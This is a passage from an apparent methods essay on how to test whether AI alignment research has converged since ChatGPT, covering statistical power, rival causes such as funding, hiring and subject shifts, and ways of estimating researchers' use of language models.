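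A different check produced false breaks in every discipline. It repeatedly resampled the 5.5 million distances between pairs of papers and refitted the model, which gave highly significant breaks in 2022, but also in 2019. With 100,000 pairs a year, each year's average is very precise, but that precision does not measure how much the averages normally vary between years. The sample size for testing a break in the trend is 11 years, not 5.5 million pairs. An analyst who treats pairs as independent observations can find a significant break in almost any year.

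### Why close matches can rise while the average holds steady

Doron-Arad and Mossel seem to contradict this study, since they found that the share of text resembling recent papers tripled. They estimated when the rise began by comparing their yearly figures with patterns that stay flat until a given year, from 2018 to 2023, and then climb in a straight line. The pattern that starts climbing in 2021 fitted best, with a correlation of 0.99.

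To check whether this was chance, they put the 11 years in all 39,916,800 possible orders and repeated the search for each. Only 720 orders fitted as well as the real one, which gives a p-value of 0.000018. These orders rearranged only 2015 to 2020, the flat part of the pattern. Repeating the search each time was good practice because it accounts for their having picked the best of six starting years.

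The test is strong evidence that matches became more common, but weak evidence about when the rise began. A steady climb since 2015 would have given an even smaller p-value, because only six orderings would have fitted as well. Doron-Arad and Mossel also give no margin of error for the starting year.

But their averages suggest that the rise started early. Matched passages made up 0.432% of a paper's text on average in 2015–2020 and 0.976% in 2021–2025. If the rise after 2020 was as linear as the correlation suggests, about 40% of it had happened by the end of 2022, when ChatGPT was a month old, so ChatGPT can't have started the rise, though it could have sustained it.

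The two studies can both be right because Bekkerman and colleagues average over all pairs of papers, while Doron-Arad and Mossel search for the few pairs that are very close. For each year, Doron-Arad and Mossel compared 300 papers in each of eight fields with 3,000 earlier ones, or 7.2 million pairs. Matched pairs rose from 290 (0.004%) in 2015 to 1,310 (0.018%) in 2025. Even if the 1,020 extra pairs had gone from having nothing in common (a distance of 1) to being identical (a distance of 0), the average distance would have fallen by only 0.00014. That drop would be too small to notice in Bekkerman and colleagues' data, where the yearly averages typically scatter around a straight line by 0.0003 to 0.0008. Yet a quarter of the papers from 2025 had a match, because each was compared with 3,000 earlier papers.

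Doron-Arad and Mossel found the same contrast in their own check of random bioinformatics passages, where very similar pairs became no more common. The disagreement therefore doesn't come only from using different databases. Boilerplate is also unlikely to explain much of it, since only about 3% of the matches lacked scientific content.

The mean pairwise distance can also fall without any increase in close matches. If half of the researchers in a varied field started studying language models, each with a different question, their papers would share more terms, but no two would need to be near-copies. Alignment research could converge in either way. A study should therefore report both the mean pairwise distance and a measure of close similarity, such as the average distance from each paper to its closest neighbour, using samples of equal size.

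### What a null result can rule out

Simple arithmetic shows how much a field could narrow without moving the average. Suppose that the average distance between papers is D, and that a share p of papers moves into a cluster where the average distance is only D/2. All other distances stay the same. The chance that both papers in a random pair belong to the cluster is p², so the new average is

(1 − p²)D + p² × D/2 = D(1 − 0.5p²)

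The table applies this formula and also gives the effective number of topics for a field that starts with 20 topics of equal size. It assumes that the papers that move come evenly from all topics and join the same one. All the figures are calculated rather than measured from real publications.

| Share of papers that move | Fall in mean pairwise distance | Effective number of topics |
|---|---|---|
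| 10% | 0.5% | 18.75 |
| 30% | 4.5% | 13.4 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 8.1 |

If a tenth of all alignment papers moved into one narrow area and the distances between them halved, that would be a major change, but the mean pairwise distance across the field would fall by just 0.5%. The distance to the nearest neighbour could react more strongly. If it also halved for the papers in the cluster, its average across the field would fall by about 5%.

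The effective number of topics drops more visibly, from 20 to 18.75, but a small sample can produce the same drop. In an unchanged field with 20 topics of equal size, a sample of 160 papers would give about 18.8 on average. Comparing two samples of 160 cancels this bias, but chance would still typically make their results differ by about 0.5. Real topics are unequal in size, which makes the chance differences larger.

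A cluster half as spread out as the field is unrealistic for some measures. Even papers on the same topic use mostly different terms, so the distances that Bekkerman and colleagues calculated may not fall much when papers converge on a topic. Suppose papers in a new cluster were 0.93 apart on average, compared with 0.98 in the whole discipline. If the cluster contained a share p of the discipline's papers, the discipline's average would fall by 0.05p². In the life sciences, where the data can't rule out an extra decline of 0.0044, up to about 30% of papers could have moved into the cluster. In physics, the limit would be about 11%.

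By the same arithmetic, a result for computer science as a whole is almost no evidence about alignment. If alignment papers made up 3% of computer science papers and the average distance among them fell by 0.05, the average for computer science would fall by 0.000045, far less than its normal variation.

A study of alignment alone avoids that dilution, but it has few early papers. The standard error of a mean pairwise distance is roughly

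2s / √n

where n is the number of papers and s is the standard deviation of the papers' own average distances from all the others. Suppose that s is 10% of the mean. The 160 safety papers from 2020–2022 in Silva and Oduro's corpus would then give a standard error of 1.6%, and the 2,022 later papers would give 0.4%. The standard error of the difference would be about 1.6%. To have an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level, a change has to be about 2.8 times as large as that, or 4.6%. By the formula above, 30% of the papers would have to move into a cluster half as spread out as the field. Collecting more recent papers would barely help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the early ones.

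### Too few years

That calculation accounts only for chance in which papers were sampled. The field also varies from year to year, for example because a large workshop takes place in one year and not the next. Including more time periods reduces the uncertainty this causes, but including more papers from the same periods doesn't.

Linden (2025), in *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length*, tested segmented regression on artificial series of 10 to 100 periods, with 10,000 datasets for each setting. Results from series of 10 periods were unreliable, and changes had to be up to four times as large to be detected as in series of 20. Linden advises caution with fewer than 20 periods. Even in a series of 20, if it was moderately autocorrelated (high values tended to follow other high values), a jump in level had to be about three times the size of the random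 disturbances to have an 80% chance of being detected. Changes in slope were harder to detect than jumps in short series and easier to detect in long ones. Bekkerman and colleagues had only 11 yearly values, three of them after 2022. They acknowledge that with so few later years, their analyses limit how much the decline could have sped up but can't rule out that it did.

van Leeuwen, Lugtig and Feskens (2024), in *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, are more optimistic. They simulated school test results and found that eight test dates could be enough to detect a fairly large change if 500 pupils took each test. The number of pupils mattered most for detecting a jump, and the number of dates mattered most for detecting a change in slope.

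The two simulations disagree mainly because they assume different kinds of noise. In van Leeuwen and colleagues' simulation, the noise comes from individual pupils, so it averages out as more of them take the test. In Linden's, it affects the whole series, so a larger sample in each period wouldn't remove it. A research field has both kinds, but with thousands of recent papers, variation between years is likely to be the larger problem, so Linden's results are the safer guide.

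An estimate based on only three values after a suspected change can depend heavily on the choice of model, as test scores from Dutch schools show. Van Leeuwen and colleagues had three test dates for one group of pupils after the first school closure of the COVID-19 pandemic. Their basic model estimated that learning slowed by 7.3 points a year after the closure. When they allowed the long-term trend to curve, the model estimated from the same data that learning sped up by 24.8 points a year. With so few later values, the model couldn't reliably separate a gradual curve from a break.

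A short baseline is just as harmful. An annual series that starts in 2020 has only three values before the break. If the values normally scatter around their trend by an amount s, extending a line through those three to 2025 gives a prediction with a standard error of 2.9s. Starting the baseline in 2015 reduces this to 1.1s. It is therefore worth extending the alignment series backwards with the dataset Kirchner and colleagues collected in 2022, as long as the same definition of alignment applies to every year.

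Analysts can also divide the same years into shorter periods, as Hubarava and Ineichen did. Monthly values won't work for the conference papers, because 160 papers over three years is fewer than five a month, and conferences publish them in batches. Preprints and forum posts appear continuously, so quarterly values may be practical for them. The years 2020 to 2025 would then provide 24 periods, just above Linden's threshold. But 24 quarters would provide less evidence than 24 years, because neighbouring quarters resemble each other more than neighbouring years do, and a slow drift that takes five years to show is no easier to see in quarters.

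### Finding the smallest detectable change

A simulation can combine all these sources of uncertainty and estimate the smallest narrowing that a particular study could detect. It should come before the real analysis, while there is still time to change the design.

1. Take the embeddings of the real papers from 2020–2022.
2. For every period in the study, draw as many papers at random as the corpus has for that period. The early pool is small, so the same paper will come up more than once. Leave out pairs made of two copies of one paper, which would look like perfect convergence.
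3. Add the earlier trend to the resulting values, along with random shocks that affect a whole period and partly carry over to the next. Base the size of the shocks on how far the real early values scatter around their trend. If there are too few early values to judge this, try several sizes.
4. After 2022, replace a share p of the papers with papers from one tight cluster, such as work on sparse autoencoders. Let the share grow gradually to its final value, as the use of chatbots did.
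5. Run the planned analysis from start to finish and record whether it reports a faster narrowing.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 several thousand times for each value of p, beginning with 0.

When p is 0, the analysis should report narrowing in no more than about 5% of the runs. If it reports narrowing more often, its p-values are too small, and the method needs fixing before anyone uses it on real data. The detection limit is the smallest p at which the analysis reports narrowing in at least 80% of the runs.

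Drawing 1,000 papers from a pool of 160 can't reproduce the closest-neighbour distances among 1,000 different papers. For this indicator, both the simulation and the real study should instead use small samples of equal size, without repeats.

The number of tests also affects the limit. Ten indicators, each measured in conference papers, preprints and forum posts, make 30 tests. At the 5% level, one or two of them would be significant by chance even if nothing had changed. Dividing 5% by 30 gives a stricter threshold of 0.17%, but only larger changes would meet it. It is better to choose one main indicator each for wording, topic and idea in advance and treat the others as supporting evidence.

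Researchers should publish the detection limit next to the result. If the limit is 30% and the indicators stay flat, the study would probably have detected a shift of 30% of the field's papers into one narrow area. It could still have missed a shift of 10% or even 20%, so researchers can't conclude that the field hasn't narrowed.

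## Funding, hiring and subject matter as rival causes

If an indicator falls faster after 2022, chatbots are only one possible cause. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Nineteen days earlier, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had filed for bankruptcy, which ended a charitable fund that had become a large donor to AI safety. Over the next three years, companies and training programmes brought hundreds of people into the field, and language models became their main subject. These changes came too close together to separate by date alone. But each should affect different people, so an analyst who knows who funded, employed and trained the authors can test for them separately.

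### The collapse of FTX

The FTX Future Fund had existed for less than a year when FTX went bankrupt. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset of 323 events in the field's history up to June 2026, records $18.7 million in named AI safety grants from the fund between February and August 2022, and puts the total at about $32 million. The fund had pledged about $160 million at its launch, though that probably included its other causes. After the bankruptcy, payments stopped and some recipients had to return money.

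More than a third of the named money, $6.6 million, went to Redwood Research, which works on controlling untrustworthy models. Redwood also received $10.7 million that year from another foundation, Open Philanthropy, so it could carry on. Recipients without a second funder would have been much worse off.

Other donors soon made up much of the lost funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which then mainly distributed Jaan Tallinn's money, gave $18.1 million in 2022. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* puts its 2023 giving at $42.3 million, while Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest of donors, puts it at $33 million. Either increase is about as large as what FTX had paid out, but the money may have gone to different people. Funding for long-term and existential risks as a whole fell by 13% between 2022 and 2024, according to a comment on *Historical EA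 funding data* (2025).

The FTX collapse should affect papers from 2023 and 2024, because research takes a year or more to reach publication. It should affect people who had FTX grants, whatever tools they used, and especially those without a company or university post. But few of the fund's grants could have led to papers by the end of 2022, so the collapse would have prevented new lines of work more than it caused a fall from the baseline. An analyst could test this by comparing the fund's grantees with similar people whom other donors supported in 2022.

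### One main funder

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has long been the field's largest donor. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes the two organizations as "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy and says that other donors could correct Coefficient Giving's blind spots.

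The Herfindahl index, used earlier for topics, can also measure the concentration of funding. If sᵢ is funder i's share of all the money, the index is

H = Σ sᵢ²

The Herfindahl index, H, is the sum of the squares of each funder's share of total funding. H is 1 if one funder provides all the funding, and 1/H is the effective number of funders. Manifund's estimates cover eight funders that made grants in 2025.

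| Funder | 2025, $ million | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72.2% | 0.522 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 10.6% | 0.011 |
| SFF | 35 | 6.2% | 0.004 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5.3% | 0.003 |
| Four others | 32.2 | 5.7% | 0.001 |
| Total | 566.2 | 100% | 0.541 |

The index is 0.54, so the field had the equivalent of 1.8 equally large funders. Modest errors in the data hardly change it. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), 86% of SFF's money went to AI, and counting only that money raises the index to 0.55. Manifund has no 2025 figure for the Astralis Foundation, but including a guess of $20 million for it lowers the index to 0.51.

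Manifund's forecasts for 2026 give an index of 0.33, or 3.0 effective funders. Coefficient Giving expects to allocate $1 billion to catastrophic risks, but its share drops to 54% because Longview, Macroscopic and others also plan to give much more and the OpenAI Foundation is due to start with about $250 million. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) notes that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders have been in the field for a long time. Some of the money counted under separate funders also comes from the same donor. Moskovitz paid for $29 million of SFF's 2026 round, and adding that to Coefficient Giving's share raises the index to 0.35.

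These figures leave out governments. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* includes them, and lists $763.6 million in individual grants and programmes across the field's whole history. The UK's AI Security Institute accounts for $159 million and ARIA, a British research agency, for $74 million. The index for that list is 0.15, or 6.7 effective funders. Some government entries are announced budgets rather than payments, and the list includes only $177 million of the roughly $305 million in Open Philanthropy's yearly totals. Using the larger figure raises the index to 0.19. A study should therefore decide in advance which funding to count, and compute the index for the same set of funders every year.

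In explaining narrowing, the change in funding concentration matters more than its level, and funding may have become less concentrated at first. Open Philanthropy gave $81.7 million to technical safety in 2021 and about $46 million to AI safety in 2023, while SFF grew. Open Philanthropy's share of the two funders' combined grants fell from 81% to between 52% and 58%. The comparison is rough, because foundations often record a multi-year grant in the year they award it. Still, the drop makes growing dependence on one funder a poor explanation for narrowing in 2023 or 2024, though a better one for narrowing in 2026.

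A field-wide index can also hide one group's dependence on a single funder. *A qualitative case for LTFF* describes the Long-Term Future Fund as sometimes the only place where technical safety researchers applied, particularly those outside universities. According to Manifund, the fund gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024, in 100 to 200 grants. The fund's public database shows only 20 grants in 2025, worth $1.2 million, and it closed in August 2026. The loss of this funding barely affects the index, but it may lead independent researchers to publish less in 2025 and 2026. A study could easily mistake that decline for an effect of the newest AI tools.

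Concentrated funding also doesn't have to mean concentrated topics, since one foundation can support many kinds of work. If its preferences do narrow the field, the topics it asks for should grow among its grantees a year or two later, and much less among other researchers. Coefficient Giving's $40 million call for technical safety proposals in 2025 and its $160 million grant to Resolution are good opportunities to test this. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) calls the Resolution grant Coefficient Giving's largest ever for AI safety. If Resolution's researchers work on a few related problems, that grant alone could change the field's topic shares by 2028.

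But topics can also grow without targeted grants. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 69 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2021 and 657 in 2025, but records only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability. Companies do much of this work, and general grants to organisations pay for some of the rest. Evaluations of AI systems had no recorded grants of their own before 2024 and have about $97 million now, mostly from governments. If papers on evaluation multiply in 2026, this funding will be a more obvious explanation than chatbots.

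### Hiring and training

By rough estimates, the number of people working full-time on technical AI safety doubled from 300 to 600 between 2022 and 2025. Companies hired some of them in large groups. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, promised it 20% of the company's computing power, and disbanded it in May 2024. A team like that can publish many papers on one topic for two years and then stop.

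Older centres of theory were shrinking in the same period. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford closed in April 2024. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where much of the work on agent foundations began, moved from technical research to communications and policy that year. These changes could plausibly explain a decline in theoretical papers after 2024, even if AI tools had no effect.

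Training programmes add people who are new to research. MATS pairs them with experienced mentors. According to Coefficient Giving, MATS reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. BlueDot Impact had trained over 4,500 people by October 2025 and has since started making grants to newcomers. Manifund counts 1,276 of these grants by 1 November 2026, all but 27 made that year, so most of the resulting papers haven't appeared yet.

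Newcomers tend to work on what their mentors work on. If training narrowed the field, similarity should be greatest among first papers, within groups that had the same mentor, and a few months after each cohort finishes. The analyst can recompute each indicator after removing papers whose first author has no earlier work in the corpus. If the narrowing disappears, established researchers didn't converge, so the explanation has to start with the newcomers.

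Hiring shouldn't count as a cause until its effects appear in the papers, because companies don't publish everything their staff do. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, studied 106,622 conference papers from 2000 to 2024 and found that collaboration with industry shrank in machine learning.

### Language models as the subject

Alignment papers may also resemble one another more because they now study the same kind of system. A 2020 paper might have tested a game-playing agent or an image classifier, whereas a 2025 paper on the same problem would probably test a language model. Wording and topics would converge even if every author wrote without AI.

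AI research as a whole changed in this way very quickly. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five leading conferences. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year (at most 3.9% of each year's total) had a keyword containing "language model". There were 944 (7.8%) in 2023 and 3,720 (18.8%) in 2025. These counts are probably too low, because a paper on jailbreaks or GPT-4 might have no keyword with that exact phrase.

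Diffusion models, which mostly generate images, spread almost as fast. Papers on them rose from about 128 (1.5%) in 2022 to 2,101 (10.6%) in 2025. Researchers don't use image generators to draft papers or search the literature, so a subject can grow this quickly even when it isn't a tool for doing either.

*Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes over 100,000 papers from 22 conferences and finds that safety topics grew fastest. Some of the growth since 2020 may come from gaps in the data. The dataset has only 264 papers from the main machine-learning conferences in 2020, compared with 4,703 in 2021, but Khanbayov and Kurban count 1,898 at NeurIPS alone in 2020.

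Training models with human preferences is an alignment technique, but most commercial language models now go through it, so many of the papers on it are ordinary engineering. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds 25 papers on the technique in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, a 71-fold increase, while its count of all safety papers grew 11-fold, from 351 to 3,813. A corpus that includes every paper on the technique will seem to converge on it even if alignment researchers have moved on to other topics.

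If the subject explains the narrowing, papers that study language models should be no more alike in 2025 than such papers were in 2021, though finding enough early ones is difficult. A second check is to replace all model names and mentions of language models with a neutral phrase such as "the system", then recompute the embeddings. If the fall in dispersion mostly disappears, much of it came from the shared subject. If it remains, the problems or methods may have converged too, although this replacement won't remove related words such as "prompt" and "token".

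### Newcomers on the forums

The forums began to change before ChatGPT was released. In 2021, none of LessWrong's main subject tags covered more than 30% of its posts. Posts about AI surged in April 2022 and soon dominated the site, while the number on other subjects stayed roughly constant. That month, Google announced its language model PaLM and OpenAI announced its image generator DALL-E 2. Two alarming and widely read posts by Eliezer Yudkowsky appeared that spring, and the first training programmes were starting to produce researchers.

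A study that places the break at November 2022 would include seven months of this influx in its baseline. Analyses of forum posts therefore also need to test for a break in April 2022. If the posts changed then and not again in 2023, ChatGPT is an unlikely cause.

New members can make a forum more repetitive without copying anyone. In 2022, some regular readers complained that many new posts seemed to repeat ideas they had already seen and didn't cite earlier work. Others started to filter out AI posts or visit less often, so people were leaving as well as joining. Repetition by new members would produce more close matches between their posts and older posts by other people. Because member profiles show joining dates, an analyst can compute the indicators separately for people who were already posting before April 2022. If their posts stay as varied as before while the whole forum narrows,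 the change in membership is probably the cause.

### Who publishes and what they publish

Changes in hiring and membership can alter a field's average even if every group carries on as before. Suppose that staff at AI companies put 70% of their papers into one topic and everyone else puts in 30%. If company staff are 20% of authors, and all authors publish equally often, the topic's share of the field is

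0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 30% = 38%

If company staff grow to 50% of authors, it becomes

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50%

The topic has gained 12 percentage points although neither group changed direction.

In practice, both the groups' sizes and their choices will change. Let w be the companies' share of papers, c the topic's share of company papers and o its share of other papers. The change in the topic's overall share splits exactly into two parts:

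- Composition: the change in w × (average c − average o)
- Direction: average w × the change in c + average (1 − w) × the change in o

Each average is over the two dates. Suppose w rises from 20% to 50% as before, but c also rises from 70% to 80% and o from 30% to 34%. The topic's share then grows from 38% to 57%. The composition part is 0.3 × (75% − 32%), or 12.9 points. The direction part is 0.35 × 10 + 0.65 × 4, or 6.1 points. Only about a third of the 19-point rise comes from changes within the groups.

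This formula works for topic shares but not for entropy or dispersion. For those, the analyst can weight the later papers so that each group counts as much as it did in the baseline. In the example, every later company paper gets a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and every other later paper a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The analyst then computes entropy from the weighted yearly topic shares and, for the mean pairwise distance, weights each pair of papers by the product of their two weights. If the fall disappears after reweighting, it came from the change in who publishes. With these weights, 1,000 papers are only about as informative as 735 unweighted ones.

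The shares have to be calculated from papers, not authors. If company staff made up 20% of authors and each published twice as many papers as a university author, they would produce a third of the papers. Papers with authors from both groups can count fractionally, so a paper with one company author and two university authors counts as one-third of a company paper.

The calculation also doesn't show whether any individual changed direction. If a theorist joins a company and starts working on interpretability, the change counts as composition, even though a person has switched topics. Following individual authors separates those who stayed in one group from those who moved, arrived or left. A change in group sizes can't explain why people who stayed switched topics. People who moved may have started using new tools in the same month they changed employers, which would make the two effects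 hard to separate.

### Collecting the data

The most direct evidence about a paper's funding is in its acknowledgements, where authors often name their funders and sometimes a training programme or a donor of computing time. Conference submissions usually leave this out to keep reviewing anonymous, so the analyst needs the final version. A paper that acknowledges no funding may still have been funded, because company staff rarely mention that their employer paid their salary.

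To collect affiliations, Li and colleagues chose conferences using CSRankings and combined DBLP's records of the conference papers with metadata from OpenAlex. A study should record where each author worked at the time of the paper, since a current profile would assign someone's university papers to a later employer. For preprints, a program often has to read the affiliations from the first page. Forum authors may use pseudonyms, so the study will have to leave some of them unclassified and report how many.

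The easiest starting point for grant data is Trace, an open database that Manifund offers to download. It combines records from the main foundations, tax filings and the archived FTX Future Fund site. AI produced most of its subject tags, which are good enough for finding grants, but a person should check any tags a study relies on. Some funders' totals are guesses. Individual grants make up only 9% of the $47 million recorded for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

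Public funding records also change and omit grants. Coefficient Giving's database leaves out the $160 million grant to Resolution, and the 2025 total listed for one of its funds fell from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks, apparently because Coefficient Giving redated or reclassified some grants. A study should save a dated copy of the records, spread multi-year grants over the years they cover, and count payments rather than pledges. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* describes the Navigation Fund as a new donor starting to make larger grants, but Manifund reports that the fund's planned $20 million a year for AI safety doesn't seem to have materialised.

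Training programmes often publish the names of their participants and mentors. Matching these names with author lists shows who entered the field through which programme and when. The match should use full names and a second detail, such as a co-author or project title, because common names will otherwise produce false links.

### Where rival causes overlap with AI use

Employment and funding also affect who uses AI tools, so these causes should not be treated as separate from AI use. Company staff, for example, can often use their employer's strongest models before anyone else. Suppose that half of all authors work at companies, that 80% of them use AI heavily compared with 40% of everyone else, and that AI has no effect on topics. As before, company staff put 70% of their papers into the topic and everyone else puts in 30%. Company staff then make up two thirds of heavy users and a quarter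 of light users, so the topic accounts for 57% of heavy users' papers and 40% of light users' papers. This 17-point gap comes entirely from where people work, and comparing heavy and light users within each group would reduce it to zero.

Grants can raise AI use directly. The Mercor AI Safety Fund, a $5 million programme listed on Manifund, covers the cost of running commercial models. Its grantees may change topic to suit the fund and use more AI because it pays for access. Funders can also affect how visible AI use is. Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's call for new safety organisations, automatically rejects submissions that appear AI-generated. This gives applicants a reason to remove the signs of AI use that a study would use to estimate exposure.

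People who study language models have accounts, credits and working code for them, so they probably use the models as research tools more than other researchers do. In that case, subject matter is a confounder. But a chatbot may also suggest projects on chatbots, and the resulting change of subject would be part of AI's effect. Adjusting for subject matter therefore poses the same dilemma as adjusting for longer reference lists.

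If AI tools help newcomers finish a first paper sooner, some of the change in who publishes is an effect of AI rather than of hiring. Comparing the estimates with and without an adjustment for who publishes shows how much the result depends on whether the newcomers would have published anyway.

The effects of AI use can't always be separated from those of employer, funder or subject. If every company author uses a strong model every day and hardly anyone else does, there are too few people to compare within each group. Before estimating anything, the analyst should count the papers in each combination of employer, funder, subject and level of AI use. Where a combination is empty or nearly so, the analyst can't tell from the publication record whether the tools or the job changed the research.

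## Estimating how much of a change is due to AI use

If there are enough papers in each combination of employer, funder and subject, the analyst can compare researchers who used AI more with those who used it less. This requires measuring AI exposure, meaning how much an author, paper or group used language models. Authors seldom report it. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) inspected 200 computer science preprints from February 2024 and found only two that disclosed using a language model to help with the writing. Analysts therefore usually estimate exposure from the text.

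### Marker words

Language models overuse certain words. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) searched 15.1 million biomedical abstracts for words that had suddenly become common. They projected each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to 2024 and compared the projection with the word's actual frequency. "Delves" was 28 times as frequent as expected. They found 379 style words with a marked excess, and counted how many abstracts contained at least one word from a chosen set. From this count, they estimated that at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts had been processed with a language model.

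The figure is a lower bound because a model can edit an abstract without adding any of the chosen words. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, derive a tighter one. Let p be the share of abstracts that would contain a marker word without AI, q the share that do contain it, and β the share that a model helped to write. Then

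β ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p)

In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with an expected 33%. The simple gap is 17 points, but the formula gives 0.17/0.67, or 25%. It corrects for the third of abstracts that would have contained "these" anyway, in which the word can't be used to detect AI use. If a set of words is so large that nearly every AI-assisted text contains at least one of them, the bound comes close to the true share.

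Using such sets, Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 89% of open-access biomedical papers from December 2025 show signs of AI-assisted writing. Their estimate for abstracts from 2024 is 31%, more than twice the older estimate of 13.5%. The samples differ somewhat, but most of the gap comes from the difference in method, so a study shouldn't combine estimates from different methods into one trend.

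In simulations with 100,000 papers a year, the new method was accurate to within 2 percentage points. It would be less reliable in a field as small as alignment, because it tests up to 19 sets of words and keeps the highest result. With a few hundred papers, much of that result would be due to chance.

### Why markers decay

"Delve" shows how quickly a marker can lose its value. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2025) reports that the share of papers using the word rose by about 1,500% between 2022 and 2024. But the word became notorious. Liang and colleagues cite research in which peer reviewers took "delve" as a sign that an author might not be a native English speaker, and writers tried to remove such words. Hubarava and Ineichen's data show that its use in preprints then fell. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article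 full texts in all fields?* (Thelwall and Kousha, 2026) reports that several other markers also declined between 2024 and 2025, while some kept rising.

Newer models may also favour different words. An analyst who keeps using a list from 2024 could therefore conclude that AI use was falling when authors were only hiding it better or had switched models. The analyst could also overestimate AI use, because people pick up words from the machine-written text they read. Kobak and colleagues can't separate this borrowing from direct use, though they expect its effect to be smaller and slower. The list of markers needs checking every year against new texts of known origin.

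Another problem is that many alignment papers print prompts and model outputs. A paper on deception might contain pages of chatbot output even if its authors wrote all their prose themselves. The analyst should remove transcripts, prompts and long quotations before counting markers.

### Estimates for a whole corpus

Liang and colleagues treat a corpus as a mixture of human-written and AI-modified sentences. If P is the distribution of words in human text and Q the distribution in AI-modified text, the corpus follows

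(1 − α)P + αQ

where α is the share of AI-modified sentences. Suppose that a word appears in 1% of human sentences, 5% of AI-modified ones and 2% of the sentences in the corpus. Then α is (2 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 25%. The actual method uses the full vocabulary and finds the α that makes the observed text most likely. Liang and colleagues took P from papers written before ChatGPT. For Q, they had a language model summarise paragraphs from such papers as outlines and then write new paragraphs from the outlines.

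On test sets with a known α between 0 and 25%, the error was below 3.5 percentage points. By September 2024, the estimated α was 22.5% for computer science abstracts and 7.7% for mathematics abstracts. The method gave 2.4% for computer science abstracts from November 2022, when ChatGPT was hardly available, so any later estimate is probably slightly too high.

These are shares of sentences, not papers. If every author let a model rewrite two sentences of a ten-sentence abstract, α would be 20% even though all of them had used AI. Light editing barely changes the estimate, which rose by only about one percentage point when Liang and colleagues had a model proofread abstracts.

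The result also depends on the model and prompts the analyst uses to produce Q. Holzwarth and colleagues note that two studies of this kind gave estimates of 35% and 18% for computer science abstracts from early 2024. For a study of alignment, such estimates are therefore more reliable for ranking groups by exposure than for measuring how much any group used AI.

### Classifying single papers

Comparing individual authors requires labeling each paper as AI-revised or not. Cong and Zhu (2024), in *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing*, trained 48 classifiers on human abstracts and revisions by GPT-3.5. Each classifier covers one field and one kind of revision, such as correcting grammar or improving clarity. On texts not used in training, precision (the share of flagged abstracts that are AI-revised) and recall (the share of AI-revised abstracts that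 are flagged) both exceeded 96%.

A classifier's precision is lower where few people use AI. Cong and Zhu estimate that authors had used GPT to revise 22% of computer science abstracts and 3.5% of mathematics abstracts by the end of 2023. The table's figures assume that those rates are correct and that the classifier catches 96% of AI-revised abstracts and wrongly flags 4% of human ones.

| Per 1,000 abstracts | Computer science | Mathematics |
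|---|---|---|
| AI-revised and flagged | 211 | 34 |
| Human-written but flagged | 31 | 39 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 87% | 47% |

More than half of the flagged mathematicians would not have used AI. The same would be true of the flagged authors of alignment papers in early 2023, when few had started using chatbots.

Detector errors distort a comparison more when they differ between groups than when they affect everyone equally. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) tested seven commercial and free detectors in March 2023. On average, they wrongly flagged 61% of 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-written, but only 5% of essays by American eighth-graders. The rate for the non-native essays fell to 12% after ChatGPT enriched their vocabulary, even though AI had then been used. Those detectors are now old, but any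 new one also needs testing on separate groups of authors.

Text-based labels of AI use can also create a false similarity if the outcome is measured in the same text, as may have happened in Feng and colleagues' study. Exposure and outcome should therefore come from different parts of a paper. Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI in 68% of passages from discussion sections in December 2025, but in only 32% of equally long passages from methods sections, so an analyst could estimate exposure from discussion sections and measure convergence in reference lists or in the coded methods.

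### Brainstorming leaves no markers

All these techniques detect AI use in drafting. A researcher who picks one of ten project ideas from a chatbot and writes the paper alone will look like a non-user, while one who has a model write up an original idea will look like a heavy user. If brainstorming with AI is what narrows a field's ideas, text-based labels may put some of the most affected researchers in the comparison group.

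Surveys can measure each use of AI separately, and the answers depend heavily on which use is asked about. In a 2024 survey of 5,229 researchers that Holzwarth and colleagues list, 28% had used AI to edit a paper and 8% to write a first draft. Alignment has only about 600 full-time technical researchers by the rough estimate for 2025, so a study could try to survey all of them. It should record, for each recent paper, whether a model suggested the question, the method or the literature, and the month the project began. Researchers may forget their AI use or prefer not to admit it, so the answers will probably understate it.

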